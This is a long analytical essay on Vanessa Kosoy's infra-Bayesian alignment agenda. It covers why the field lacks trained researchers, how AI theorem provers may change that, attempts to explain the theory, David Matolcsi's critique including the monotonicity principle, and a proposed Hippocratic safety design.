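Kosoy asks for people who have proved an original theorem because the write-up is partly a trial. She said that outstanding participants in the 2025 programme would be prime candidates for later grants or positions. In those, they would have to find their own results. Someone who has proved an original theorem has already worked on a problem without knowing whether it had a solution. They are also more likely to notice gaps in a proof, so the mentor has less to check.

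### What training costs the founder

Mentors were already scarce in 2019, when commenters discussed the problem under *Announcement* by Mowshowitz and Slepnev, a post naming the winners of an alignment prize. One commenter, crediting another called Raemon, wrote that senior researchers were the field's scarcest resource. The same commenter doubted that money would help, because mentoring takes time from research and evaluating grants, and suggested mentoring people in teams, letting beginners help each other, borrowing mentors from other fields to teach general research skills, and preparing better introductory material. Kosoy offered about four hours a week and asked how to let people know.

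Kosoy followed it with a post of her own, *Offer of collaboration and/or mentorship*. She wrote that her programme had many open problems and "only one person working on it (me)". Sixteen people contacted her. She accepted three, and all of them dropped out within months. Kosoy could not say whether she was a poor mentor, had chosen the wrong candidates, had no suitable candidates to choose from, or was unlucky. A shortage of trained people would explain a lack of suitable candidates, but perhaps none of the other possibilities. By then she had stopped offering mentorship, but she still offered to collaborate with people who had a record of original research and needed little guidance.

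For a founder, choosing trainees who are likely to stay and succeed matters much more than keeping the weekly calls short. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each trainee takes four hours of her time a week for three months, or 52 hours in total. If half of the trainees stay, she spends 104 hours for each lasting colleague, which is less than three weeks of full-time work. If one in ten stays, she spends 520 hours, or 13 weeks. She can easily spare the first amount, but the second takes a quarter of a year's research for every person who stays. In the CORAL grant request, Kosoy lists an insufficiently skilled hire among the most likely causes of failure.

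Mentoring could take less time away from research than estimated, since many researchers manage only two to five hours of hard thinking a day and could mentor in the remaining time. It could also take more, because reading a flawed proof requires hard thinking too.

Strict requirements also shrink the pool of candidates. When interest in the 2025 programme was modest, Kosoy asked people who might qualify but weren't interested what had held them back. One commenter had put off the decision until after a learning theory course that had seemed vaguely connected with the programme. This is far too little evidence to tell whether qualified people were scarce or uninterested. In the end, a lack of funding stopped the programme.

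### How many people one judge can support

If each of the 18 directions had one researcher who needed four hours of guidance a week, Kosoy would have to spend 72 hours a week guiding them. If she kept half of a 40-hour week for her own research, she could guide five people. Beyond five, the number of open problems matters little unless the researchers can judge for themselves what is worth doing.

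Some problems need little judgement from the founder. If a conjecture is stated exactly, whoever proves or refutes it knows it is settled, and any specialist can check the proof. Foster and colleagues, for example, made significant progress on one of Kosoy's directions from outside the programme.

Problems that call for new definitions are harder to delegate. For example, someone defining a metacognitive agent has to know what the rest of the theory will require of the definition, and Kosoy and Appel probably still hold most of that knowledge. Two people working separately may also choose incompatible definitions. Kosoy's claim about parallel work is therefore convincing for precise conjectures but much less so for open-ended goals such as the frugal universal prior. Adding one person who can judge whether new work is relevant might help the agenda more than adding several who can only prove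 the conjectures they are given.

### When AI can prove the theorems

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in complexity theory that had been open since the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later that day. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products of entries, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. This makes the determinant much easier to compute, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows only polynomially with the size *n* of the table. The new proofs show that no method this efficient exists for the permanent.

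Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of roughly exp((log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, while OpenAI's has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Since *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), exp((log *n*)^*c*) eventually outgrows every polynomial for any fixed *c* above 1. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, considers this a higher standard of certainty than journals normally require.

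The same post describes a case closer to the work Kosoy offers newcomers. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the networks with the lowest total weight that connect a set of points, solving a problem that had been open for decades. They write that AI generated the main ideas entirely, and that they then verified, simplified and clarified the work. The three wrote up the result, but people may not keep even that role. The mathematician Michael Freedman argues that people should leave loose ends to AI, which excels at them, and concentrate on the largest questions (Freedman (2026), in *Mathematicians*).

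AI has also changed daily work in learning theory, the LTA's parent field. The learning theorists Kearns and Roth (2026) report in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (part of which also appears in the University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*) that AI tools can turn a high-level sketch into a rigorous proof. They add that AI agents often find proofs that are standard in a field the human author doesn't know. This could be very useful for the LTA, which draws on topology, category theory and complexity theory. A newcomer may no longer need all 11 courses to get a lemma proved, but would still need some of them to understand why the lemma matters.

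One alignment group already works this way. The start-up Resolution wanted a Lean version of the resolution of singularities, a theorem that singular learning theory depends on. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, one researcher developed a 112-page plan with AI agents and then let an orchestrating agent carry it out. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 (roughly a third of what CORAL reported spending in a year), and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. The agents followed a proof from the literature, so the example shows how cheap it has become to carry out a proof once somebody knows what to prove.

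This could greatly help a founder with good ideas and little time. Kosoy could give an outlined idea to AI agents rather than to a trainee, and with a Lean proof she would no longer need to check every step herself. She would still have to check that the formal statement means what she intended, and to choose the definitions, which some mathematicians regard as the hard part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a theorem that he knew was true as soon as he had conceived of it. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding a framework that made it easy to express. Similarly, the urn calculation for infra-Bayesian updating is school arithmetic once someone has decided that a belief should include unnormalised weights and the payoff from the branch that didn't happen.

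If so, a record of original theorems is a less direct test of what the agenda needs than it used to be. Dropping the requirement would be premature, because people mostly learn to choose good definitions by trying to prove things with bad ones. The write-up projects gave newcomers some of that practice, and it isn't clear what would replace them. Freedman also acknowledges a risk in his advice to work on the largest questions. He quotes the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who gave up on P versus NP because he could not distinguish working on it from doing nothing. A newcomer who spends a year on definitions may have the same trouble, and so may the mentor deciding whether to keep paying.

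Human judgement may not stay scarce for long, either. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, Borretti (2026) expects AI to surpass people in taste and in choosing problems, after which nobody will need to understand the results.

That last step is hard to accept for alignment. Kosoy wants proofs so that people can examine the assumptions behind an AI design, and they can't do this if nobody understands the theory. Relying on AI to choose the definition of "aligned" would also mean trusting it on the point in question. Better AI could still reduce the number of people the agenda needs to a few who understand it well.

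Kosoy does not appear to have said publicly in 2026 how AI provers affect her need for collaborators. Her January call still required original theorems, but it predated the autumn's results by months. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum post by an academic mathematician, describes colleagues who fear for their jobs and ask what to do now, while senior researchers leave for AI companies. One commenter recommended Kosoy's agenda, among others, to them.

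If many of these mathematicians are looking for a new purpose, trained people may be easier to find than when Kosoy first advertised. But TsviBT, a commenter who used to work on agent foundations, doubts that it is feasible to direct people to the parts of the alignment problem that matter. Another commenter thinks many of the problems are ill-defined or intractable, and a working mathematician agreed. Neither commenter was writing specifically about the LTA, but more training would not resolve their doubts, which concern the problems researchers would be given.

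## The view that the theory is badly explained

Some of the people who gave up on infra-Bayesianism already knew the mathematics, so they did not stop for lack of training. They might have stopped because the texts are badly written.

### Readers who gave up

In *Job Offering*, Abram Demski (2022) advertised for someone who could explain the theory better. He found the theory very promising, but several people had told him that they "bounced off" the existing texts, and he was tempted to conclude that almost everyone did. He based this impression on a few conversations, and people who got on well with the posts had less reason to mention it to him. His own experience is stronger evidence. He specializes in agent foundations, and had carefully worked through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but he still couldn't confidently apply the ideas in his research.

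Commenters on the advertisement told similar stories. A mathematician who had once been excited about rigorous alignment research had also tried to learn the theory and given up. This commenter could not tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about, and suggested that good pay might attract people who were undecided. The complaint is partly about the writing, but the commenter also wanted evidence that the effort would be worthwhile before making it. Another commenter had read four of the posts, went back to them after reading the advertisement, and still could not say in words what an inframeasure is.

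Difficult notation can also lead readers to put off a post and then forget it. Kosoy's post on infra-Bayesian physicalism had no comments after more than five weeks, according to *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* (2022). One reader replied that they had put off reading it because of the dense, novel notation, and then forgot about it. The reader also had a new baby and a paper to revise, and the holidays fell within those five weeks, so notation was only part of the cause.

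The original posts were not designed as an introduction. Appel had planned to collect Kosoy's scattered notes in one short post, but while they worked out the details, Kosoy found a more general theory, and they ended up writing down five months of research. The topic page *Infra-Bayesianism* on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the posts, lists reading times that add up to 82 minutes for the first three posts and another 153 for their proofs, though few people can read proofs that fast. The first post received 111 points from readers' votes, the second 41 and the third 22, so interest seems to fall sharply where the mathematics starts.

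One commenter thought that slow uptake was normal. Judea Pearl developed causal graphs, diagrams for reasoning about cause and effect, in the 1980s, and many people took a very long time to understand them. If infra-Bayesianism is as important, it may also need decades. But unimportant theories stay obscure for decades too, so the comparison can't show whether infra-Bayesianism is important. Decades may also be too long for researchers who hope to finish before AI becomes dangerous.

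Demski wanted someone to write new explanations from the ground up, help with a textbook and exercises, and edit further posts. Applicants had to be able to fully understand the mathematics, including topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis. Research on the agenda has much the same requirements, so the search for an explainer drew on the same small pool of people. One commenter proposed a wiki instead, so that nobody would have to master the whole theory before improving a part of it. Someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who produced anything, and the reply was yes but didn't name the person.

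### Attempts to explain it better

The first attempt to address this was a group read-through on a Discord server, which Appel and Kosoy announced in the 2020 introduction. They offered to answer questions and hoped to find collaborators. A read-through suits dense material because a reader stuck on one definition often can't follow the next. But people had to ask Appel for a link, and the answers were not added to the posts that later readers found.

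Adam Shimi published a long guide in January 2021 that describes where the theory fits into earlier research, maps the posts, and follows one path through them to problems in which somebody predicts the agent's decision. He considered only finitely many outcomes to avoid functional analysis, so a measure is a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and ordinary linear algebra is enough. Shimi thought a detailed reading would take between two hours and a whole afternoon. He wrote the guide as preparation for the original posts rather than a replacement, and Demski's advertisement 14 months later suggests that most readers needed more. One commenter on the advertisement had found Kosoy's interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) easier than any of the texts.

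Two shorter introductions appeared in May 2022. Thomas Larsen explained realizability with a world made of two bits and with a person trying to imagine an entire Minecraft world, then moved on to decision theory. A reader asked how the agent chooses its set of environments, since an agent that prepared for every possible one would do crazy things. This is a good question that the introduction left open.

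The other introduction, *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022) by a blogger called Jan, requires only school mathematics and covers the update rule. Jan imagines looking for a phone in a dark room, with two rival guesses about where it is. A light blinks, which fits one guess much better than the other. The rule contains a function *g*, which represents how much the agent cares about outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. If *g* is 0, the result is close to applying Bayes' rule to each guess, apart from a shared scaling factor. If *g* is 1, the guess that fits the light badly receives a large extra term. Jan concludes that the agent never fully discards that guess and will return to it at the slightest sign of trouble.

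This conclusion appears to be backwards. In the urn example, *g* is the payoff of 1 on yellow. The urn with no black balls made the message "not yellow" least likely, and it receives the largest extra number. But that number is a payoff, not a degree of belief, so it makes the urn look better whichever bet the agent chooses. The agent then has less reason to worry about that urn when looking for the worst case. Jan had read the authors' motivation for the rule at least twice without following the first part of it, and admitted to having only a superficial understanding. Only someone who already understands the theory well can simplify it correctly, and there were very few such people to check the result.

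Appel took a different approach in *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (September 2022). Appel argued that reading alone doesn't teach people to prove things or to use the theory on other problems, so the exercises lead them to reinvent the basics. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Larsen added definitions, proof sketches and commentary during a summer fellowship. Viktoria Malyasova was the most prominent of those who tested the problems and supplied solutions.

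The sheet builds up to a result called the Fundamental Theorem of Inframeasures, which has a simple picture behind it. Draw a concave curve, one that bends downwards like a hill, and then all the straight lines that lie on or above it. At every point, the height of the curve equals the height of the lowest line. Each line has a slope and an intercept, and these correspond to the weight and the extra number in an a-measure. Valuing payoffs with a concave curve is therefore the same as taking the worst case over a set of a-measures, provided the curve meets some further conditions:

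- It never falls as payoffs rise, which rules out negative weights.
- It never rises faster than the payoffs do, which keeps the total weight at or below 1.
- It gives a payoff of zero a value of at least zero, which keeps the extra numbers from being negative.

A reader first proves this for ordinary curves and then for functions of functions, where the weights become measures. At least two readers worked through much or all of the sheet and published their solutions. Published solutions are a better sign of understanding than votes or praise, although Appel acknowledged that the theorem is some distance from much of the later research. One reader asked where to find a list of open problems, which someone ready to contribute would want next. Appel expected to release more sheets, but LessWrong's topic page lists only this one.

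Later that month, Parker and Garrod released *Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2022), a video series for beginners. The first four videos cover background that many viewers can skip, and the rest explain the theory, the wider agenda and one alignment protocol based on it. The two had spent about 400 hours between them learning the theory, mostly through the exercises, and about 320 more on writing, filming and editing, which together equal 18 weeks of full-time work for one person. The series has 140 points, more than any other guide on the topic page.

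Several more texts followed in 2023, including a non-technical explanation by David Matolcsi and entries for a small bounty on restating the theory as game theory. In August, a writer called Lorxus published a rewrite of about 12,000 words for people who know some decision theory, linear algebra, topology and measure theory. Lorxus dropped most of the original notation to make the text easier for people who hadn't read the 2020 posts. In September, another writer added a companion at the level of a high school probability class, with exercises and answers, and published it unfinished because it would otherwise have gone unpublished.

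The response to the rewrite shows what three years of guides had still not explained. A reader who knew linear algebra but no measure theory guessed that the agent keeps a convex set of distributions, removes the impossible ones and picks the action with the best worst case. The reader suspected this was wrong but did not know why. The reason can be shown with the urn example, using fractions and two bets. Here the complaint about bad explanation is fully justified, because the reader had the right question and enough mathematics to follow the answer.

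Kosoy's recorded lectures came out in October 2024. She had given them to her MATS scholars, so the lectures are aimed at people who have already passed her selection and can ask her questions. They leave out infra-Bayesian physicalism and metacognitive agents, and Kosoy apologised for the bad sound.

Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, published between May and December 2025, is the most complete introduction so far. MIRI commissioned the work and Gelb continued it at CORAL, where Kosoy was available to comment on it. After the motivating examples, Gelb explains ordinary reinforcement learning theory, including regret and traps, before generalising each idea to credal sets. The fourth part has a practical use, because it shows that an agent can group many states of its world together, stay agnostic about the details within each group, and still have a performance guarantee for the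 full problem. The last part covers agents that face predictors. One reader called the opening post, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the best explanation they had seen.

Gelb's five posts take an estimated 79 minutes to read, almost exactly as long as the three posts from 2020, but the proofs take 24 minutes instead of 153. Better writing explains only part of the drop in proof time, since Gelb mostly stays with credal sets and proves less. Votes fall from 57 points for the first post to 16 for the last. They are a poor measure of readership, but they suggest that many people still want to know why the theory exists and far fewer want to learn how it works.

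Some organisers have started to rely on this material. The organiser of a five-week alignment programme found research guides so much harder to write than expected that the programme started late (*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, 2025). The organiser planned to begin next time with a reading list that links to Gelb's sequence and Appel's exercises.

### Guides to a theory that keeps changing

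Appel and Kosoy advise newcomers against starting with their own 2020 sequence, partly because its notation is obsolete. But some of its results are not available anywhere else, so a newcomer who starts with Gelb's sequence and wants those results has to learn a second vocabulary. For example, the 2020 posts describe agents that maximise their lowest expected payoff, using objects called sa-measures. Gelb expresses the same idea with agents that minimise their highest expected loss, and the corresponding objects are called supracontributions.

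Some of the changes affect more than names. One concerns the "Nirvana trick" for dealing with predictors. Suppose an agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that holds 1 dollar. A predictor has put 100 dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the second box. With the trick, the agent considers one hypothesis for each possible prediction and pretends that it receives an infinite reward if that prediction is wrong.

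| Agent's choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | 100 | Infinite | 100 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | 1 | 1 |

The worst case is never a wrong prediction, so the agent compares 100 with 1 and takes only the closed box. The early guides by Shimi and Larsen both presented this as a trick. In a later review of the 2020 introduction, Appel reported that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows directly from the mathematics in its most elegant form. Readers of the early guides would have learned the correct method with the wrong reason for using it.

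People writing guides to the theory noticed that their guides were going out of date while they were still writing them. Shimi left out a post on the theory that was published between his first draft and his final version. Parker and Garrod expected parts of their video on the alignment protocol to be out of date by the time people watched it. When readers asked Lorxus for a plain summary, Lorxus doubted that one still made sense now that the foundations had changed so much.

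In 2022, even Kosoy did not know which version of the theory would last. In the comments on Demski's advertisement, she wrote that physicalism seemed to work better with one class of hypotheses, while her first learning algorithms pointed to a class even narrower than credal sets. She also questioned whether a good update rule was as important as good learning algorithms. Anyone who spent hundreds of hours explaining the general theory then might have explained parts that the agenda would hardly use.

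This may be why Appel planned a "living textbook" that would change along with the research, though the topic page does not list one. Keeping it current would have taken time from one of the two people who could advance the theory, and an outsider would have had to follow every change to do it. Waiting for the foundations to settle would save that effort, but they would settle sooner if more people worked on the theory.

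### Which guides led to new research

If poor explanation was the main obstacle, better texts should bring in more people who contribute results of their own. The guide writers are a useful group to check because they already understood the theory better than nearly all of their readers. The table uses the posts on LessWrong's topic page, which does not show co-authors, so it may miss some contributions.

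| Author | Explanation | Research on the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Shimi | Guide, January 2021 | None listed |
| Thomas Larsen | Introduction, May 2022; exercises | None listed |
| Jan | Introduction, May 2022 | None listed |
| Jack Parker and Connall Garrod | Exercises and videos, September 2022 | None listed |
| David Matolcsi | Non-technical explanation, April 2023 | Analysis of performance guarantees, two months earlier |
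| Lorxus | Rewrite, August 2023 | Entry for ALTER's prize, September 2023 |
| Brittany Gelb | Sequence, May to December 2025 | Treatment of prediction problems, in the last part of the sequence |

Most of them explained the theory but did not go on to do research on it. Parker and Garrod are the most striking case, because they had put in hundreds of hours and helped write exercises designed to teach people to prove things. Jan's stated reason for moving on was that time was short and there was a lot else to explore. Only Lorxus clearly went on from writing a guide to attempting separate research. Matolcsi did the analysis before writing the popular explanation. Gelb's final part goes beyond summary, because it includes a theorem on when the best policy for the infra-Bayesian model is also best for the original prediction problem. But Gelb was by then working within Kosoy's group.

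Several people did new research without writing a general guide. Gergely Szücs applied the theory to quantum mechanics, and Hannah Gabor published a post on infra-Bayesian haggling. Ogren found new definitions that remove the biggest limitation of infra-Bayesian physicalism. Under the old definitions, roughly speaking, an agent could never treat the running of a computation as bad, which is a problem if the agent is supposed to care about suffering. Malyasova, who tested the exercises in 2022, posted on fixed points in population games the following March. Her case fits the prediction best, although she had already written about a related theorem months before the exercises came out.

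The number of contributors grew. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy was not aware of much active research by other people that obviously fitted well with the theory, though she mentioned a recent post by Demski. The later contributors arrived after most of the early guides, but that doesn't show that the guides brought them in. Ogren, Kosoy's spouse, edited her lectures, and Szücs's first post on the topic page came out of a MATS research sprint. Both could get explanations in person, which may have mattered more than any text. Gelb's case is similarly ambiguous, because a salary, access to Kosoy and the work of writing a guide came at the same time.

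There is little sign that the guides brought in mathematicians from outside alignment. The day after Demski's advertisement appeared, Rogers (2022) shared it with a community of category theorists in *Infrabayesianism*, suggesting that they might be able to spot flaws in the theory's abstractions. Rogers hoped to learn the theory eventually. The *infra-Bayesianism* page on nLab, a wiki popular with category theorists, dates from May 2023 and has four sentences.

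People who read a guide and never post about it do not appear in any of these records. Some may use the ideas privately. Others may have understood the theory well and decided against it, in which case the explanation worked but did not help the agenda. The topic page also omits published work, such as the 2026 paper on building and testing agents with a-measures.

Gelb's sequence is the best text, but it has had the least time to make a difference. Gelb finished it in December 2025, a month before Kosoy's latest call for applicants. A newcomer who started the full reading list then could easily have needed most of 2026 to finish it.

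## The view that the theory repays too little of the effort

David Matolcsi had a background in pure mathematics and spent three and a half months as a MATS fellow under Kosoy, who answered his questions throughout. He learned enough to write a technical analysis of what infra-Bayesian agents can guarantee and a popular explanation of the theory. He then decided to look into other approaches, a decision that a lack of training or bad writing doesn't explain well. In a long, mostly critical review from February 2023, he argued that the theory had produced few results and would probably not matter much for real AI.

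On LessWrong, the review has 109 points and the technical analysis he published the same day has 9. That drop is even steeper than the one across the original posts.

Matolcsi wrote that he was not even close to understanding the theory in real detail, and that according to Kosoy only three people in the world fully understood the original sequence. The original posts also misled him. They begin with large problems and continue with long stretches of formulas, so he presumed that the formulas solved most of the problems. With clearer posts, he would have realized his mistake sooner and might also have left sooner.

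Matolcsi also came to think he had chosen the agenda because it was closest to his training, which he considered a poor reason. He had met other mathematicians who chose it the same way, and he compared himself to a man with a hammer looking for nails. If this is common, the agenda's mathematics attracts people who may leave once they compare agendas by importance. He advised newcomers who care about the agenda's questions to try their own solutions before spending months on measure theory. He later worked at the European AI Office. He remained interested in abstract problems and wrote a series of posts on infinite ethics and the origin of Bayesian priors.

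### Ideal agents and real ones

The review's broadest objection applies to the whole LTA. Matolcsi first explains why someone might study ideal agents. Predicting the moves of AlphaZero, a chess program, from its artificial neurons is very hard. But its play approximates perfect play, which is simple to define, and a perfect player never falls for the scholar's mate, a well-known early checkmate. AlphaZero therefore probably won't either. A theory of ideal agents might support similar predictions about advanced AI.

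He accepts this in principle but doubts that the first dangerous AI systems will be close enough to the ideal. He imagines a system that can copy itself and is about as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller combined. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind in response to evidence, but understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents would not have helped the British generals predict his movements.

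The comparison is convincing for prediction but less so for design. Nobody designed Napoleon, whereas Kosoy hopes that people will build AI on principles they understand, or find a theory of deep learning that connects to hers. Matolcsi considered both possibilities and expected opaque training methods to produce transformative AI first. This disagreement is about timing and what AI companies will do, so no theorem about infra-Bayesian agents can settle it.

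### What the guarantees cover

Infra-Bayesianism was supposed to guarantee decent performance in worlds that the agent cannot fully describe. Matolcsi (2023), in *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*, examines this with a game in which the agent repeatedly guesses the next bit of a sequence. A bit is 0 if its position is divisible by a square above 1 (4, 9, 16 and so on) and 1 otherwise, so every fourth bit is 0. The agent's hypotheses cover only sequences produced by finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory, and no such machine produces this sequence for long.

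An ordinary learner can have low regret on every one of its hypotheses and still guess a particular sequence of bits wrong forever. It can take any good policy and add an exception that guesses the opposite of the correct next bit as long as the bits so far match the sequence. Under the learner's hypotheses, this exception almost never applies, so it adds almost no regret. Matolcsi explains in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) that a broader set of hypotheses doesn't remove the problem, because the exception can use a sequence that is unlikely under all of those too.

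An infra-Bayesian agent can have the hypothesis that every fourth bit is 0 and that an opponent, who knows the agent's policy, chooses the rest. The best policy guesses 0 on every fourth bit and gets at least a quarter of its guesses right. If a policy would get far fewer than a quarter right on the sequence above, the opponent could choose that sequence, since it obeys the rule, and the policy would have high regret under this hypothesis. A policy with low regret under all the agent's hypotheses must therefore get about a quarter of the bits right, even though none of the hypotheses describes the whole sequence.

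This guarantee is weak, though better than none. An agent that always guesses 1 satisfies it easily. About 61% of its guesses are right, but it misses every fourth bit, where the simple rule applies. Matolcsi would have found it more natural to prove that the agent learns those bits. Kosoy replied that overall success is what counts, and that a wrong guess on some bits might make others easier to guess.

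Ordinary Bayesian methods may also do better than the motivating examples suggest. Matolcsi's technical post discusses a 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences like the one in Kosoy's example, where only the even bits follow a rule. They proved that a normalised version of Solomonoff induction, the idealised Bayesian method that AIXI uses, learns to predict the regular bits. But this method needs unlimited computing power, and the sequences don't react to the agent.

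An infra-Bayesian guarantee is only as valuable as the regularities that the agent's hypotheses can express. Matolcsi suspects that hypotheses good enough for the real world would have to be unfeasibly detailed, which is the same objection that infra-Bayesians raise against Bayesian hypotheses. Kosoy answers that a Bayesian agent with limited computing power has to assume that the whole universe is simple and easy to compute, which is false, while an infra-Bayesian agent only has to assume that the universe has some simple, easy-to-compute properties that it can exploit.

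Her assumption is much easier to believe, but it doesn't establish how useful those properties are. In the guessing game, a rule that covers a quarter of the bits guarantees a quarter of the points. An AI that had to defend people against a hostile AI would need far better coverage, and it is unclear whether hypotheses that a computer could handle would provide it.

### Planning for the worst

The worst-case rule may also make an agent too pessimistic. One reader of the original posts pointed out that in the worst case he would have a stroke in the next few seconds, yet he doesn't plan his life around this. Kosoy replied that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. It has a prior over many hypotheses, and one of them can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. The agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly.

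For example, suppose crossing a bridge is worth 1 if the bridge holds and 0 if it doesn't, while a detour is worth 0.4 for certain. Under one hypothesis, the bridge holds with probability at least 90%. The other hypothesis allows any probability. An agent that considered only the worst case across both hypotheses would value crossing at 0 and take the detour. An infra-Bayesian agent that gives the two hypotheses equal weight values crossing at ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0 = 0.45, so it crosses. As Kosoy roughly puts it, the agent assumes the worst only about things that are unknowable as well as unknown.

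This answers the objection about the stroke, but some pessimism remains. When a reading group asked whether such a "maximally paranoid" agent would do worse than a Bayesian one in ordinary conditions, Matolcsi agreed that it could be unnecessarily paranoid. An agent that does not know whether a probability is above or below 50% may refuse an even bet on either side. He and Kosoy find this acceptable, and people often refuse such bets too. In the guessing game, the agent must also consider that its opponent may be showing it a pattern only to exploit its trust later.

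Another commenter thought the worst-case rule would mislead an agent in places that are already worse than chance would make them. Meteorites falling at random on a minefield would improve it by destroying some of the mines, but an agent that expects every unknown change to be for the worse would not see this. Kosoy's reply about the stroke helps here too, because the agent could learn that explosions clear mines. Until it learned this, though, its caution would favour leaving the mines alone.

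### Results about the theory itself

When asked to explain the theory's major results, Matolcsi answered that he didn't know of many. Kosoy pointed to a list of results. Matolcsi had also said that infra-Bayesian physicalism had produced none, which Kosoy called unfair because the original post contains theorems, although not major ones. Matolcsi partly conceded this but distinguished between internal and external results. Cauchy's integral formula is an internal result of complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. The prime number theorem is an external result because complex analysis helped prove it, and it answered a question people had asked before complex analysis existed. Matolcsi considered three of the five results on Kosoy's list internal and one external, and could not judge the other.

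The external result concerns Newcomb's problem, the game with two boxes and a predictor. Matolcsi agrees with Kosoy that an agent has to learn from playing or watching that it faces a predictor. According to Kosoy, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can fail to reach the best reward in repeated games of this type, while an infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches it. The proof requires that the game never depend on what the agent would do after an observation that can't occur.

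One commenter on the review was not persuaded, because the early solution seemed to produce only what its designers had built into it. Kosoy explained that newer versions of the theory don't need that trick. The commenter thanked her but had concluded that their philosophical approaches differed too much to justify studying the theory in depth. A clearer text would probably not have changed that decision.

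Kosoy also thinks the line between internal and external results is fuzzy. If infra-Bayesianism is to be part of a theory of agents, a theorem about infra-Bayesian agents already addresses the original question. A regret bound for a simple bandit may be a step towards much stronger bounds, and a strong enough bound would be evidence that an algorithm has general intelligence. She is comfortable with a programme that produces only internal results for a long time.

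That is a reasonable position for a founder who expects decades of work, but it gives little help to a newcomer who has to choose an agenda now. A programme that is slowly succeeding and one that will never succeed could both produce only internal results for ten years. Matolcsi himself called the output impressive for basically two people working on hard problems for a few years. His complaint was partly that outsiders believed more had been achieved. For example, a group of young researchers had asked him whether one could already combine several competing scientific theories in a single infra-Bayesian model.

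### The monotonicity principle

Under the original definitions of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent can only act as if no event had negative value. Kosoy calls this the monotonicity principle and acknowledges that it is a serious problem. Matolcsi (2023) argues in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* that the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism and one plausible moral assumption, even without physicalism.

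The assumption is that the harm of identical suffering grows more slowly than the number of copies. Suppose a computer simulates a person in pain and runs every step twice to check for errors. It has in effect run the simulation twice, but this hardly seems twice as bad. Physicalism goes further and treats two identical copies as no different from one.

An agent is offered a terrible trade in which it creates a person who suffers for a hundred years, and a child gets an ice cream. In this example, the ice cream is worth 1, and *n* identical copies of the suffering person do 1,000 × √*n* of harm.

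| Copies the agent assumes already exist | Harm from one more copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 100 | About 50 |
| 1 million | 0.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0005 |

An agent that assumes the worst about everything it has no information on will assume that unobserved parts of the universe, such as the insides of quarks, already contain enormous numbers of copies of the suffering, so one more does almost no harm. For ice cream, the worst case is that there are no hidden copies, so this one counts in full. The agent therefore accepts the suffering in exchange for the ice cream. A Bayesian may also believe in a huge universe, but has no reason to expect more hidden copies of the suffering than of the ice cream.

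Counting every copy fully would avoid the problem, but physicalism relies on not doing so, so it would need reworking. Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism allows this because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent refines its picture of the world. She conjectured that this matters for learning, but did not know whether it was necessary. She stressed that she was not proposing to build an AI on these assumptions any time soon.

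Matolcsi reports that Kosoy sometimes considered accepting the principle, reasoning that such an AI would still create little suffering because it could use the same resources to create happiness. Matolcsi strongly opposed this, and the reasoning does seem unreliable. In the ice cream example, the suffering brings about the good outcome, so the agent loses nothing by causing it.

Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removed the restriction from physicalism in April 2025, two years after Matolcsi's post. This is a substantial answer to his most disturbing objection and suggests that the principle came from a particular set of definitions. It is less clear whether the paper also answers his more general argument, which relies only on worst-case planning and the assumption about copies. The topic page shows no comments on Ogren's post, so critics have not said there whether it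 satisfies them.

### From a regret bound to a safe AI

Even strong regret bounds would help with alignment only if good performance implied safe behaviour. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning algorithms as a model for future AI, doubted that implication well before Matolcsi's review, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021). He described his confidence as low and included Kosoy's replies.

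Kosoy starts with a precise property that would make an AI safe and looks for algorithms that provably have it, while many alignment researchers start with an algorithm that might lead to very capable AI and try to make it safe. In 2021 she proposed one such safety property, the Hippocratic principle, which requires that the AI not make things worse, judged by the user's own beliefs, than if the user acted alone.

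In one design based on this principle, the user and the AI share a keyboard. The AI watches and learns to predict what the user might do and how the user would later judge the results. Suppose the user's behaviour has at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next hour. The AI draws five courses of action from its prediction of that behaviour and picks the one it expects the user to be happiest with later. The chance that any of the five is catastrophic is at most 5%, so the risk from the AI's choice is also at most 5%. The AI takes over only if it can show that the expected benefit outweighs the extra risk. A regret bound limits how wrong its predictions can be, and the user has to be a good judge of the danger.

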